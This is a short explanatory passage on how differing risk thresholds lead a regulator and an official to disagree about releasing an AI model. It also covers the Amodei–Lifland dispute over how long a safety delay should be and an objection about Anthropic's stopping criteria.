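The regulator in the earlier example, who will accept at most a 5% chance of danger, in effect treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who would restrict a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous treats the two errors as equally bad. After a low score from a test that the regulator only half trusted, the chance of danger was nearly 12%. The regulator would block the release and the official would allow it, though they agree about the evidence. If both had trusted the test, the low score would have reduced the chance to about 1%, and both would allow the release. Better science can end such a disagreement only if it moves the estimate below 5% or above 50%.

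Amodei says that a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks "many years" are necessary. Much of this gap seems to come from how much safety each requires. Lifland wants the risk to be very small, and wants to know "with high confidence" how to align superintelligent AI before anyone builds it. Both could be right about what two years of research would achieve.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Anthropic could partly answer this objection without new research by publishing a list of the results that would make it stop.
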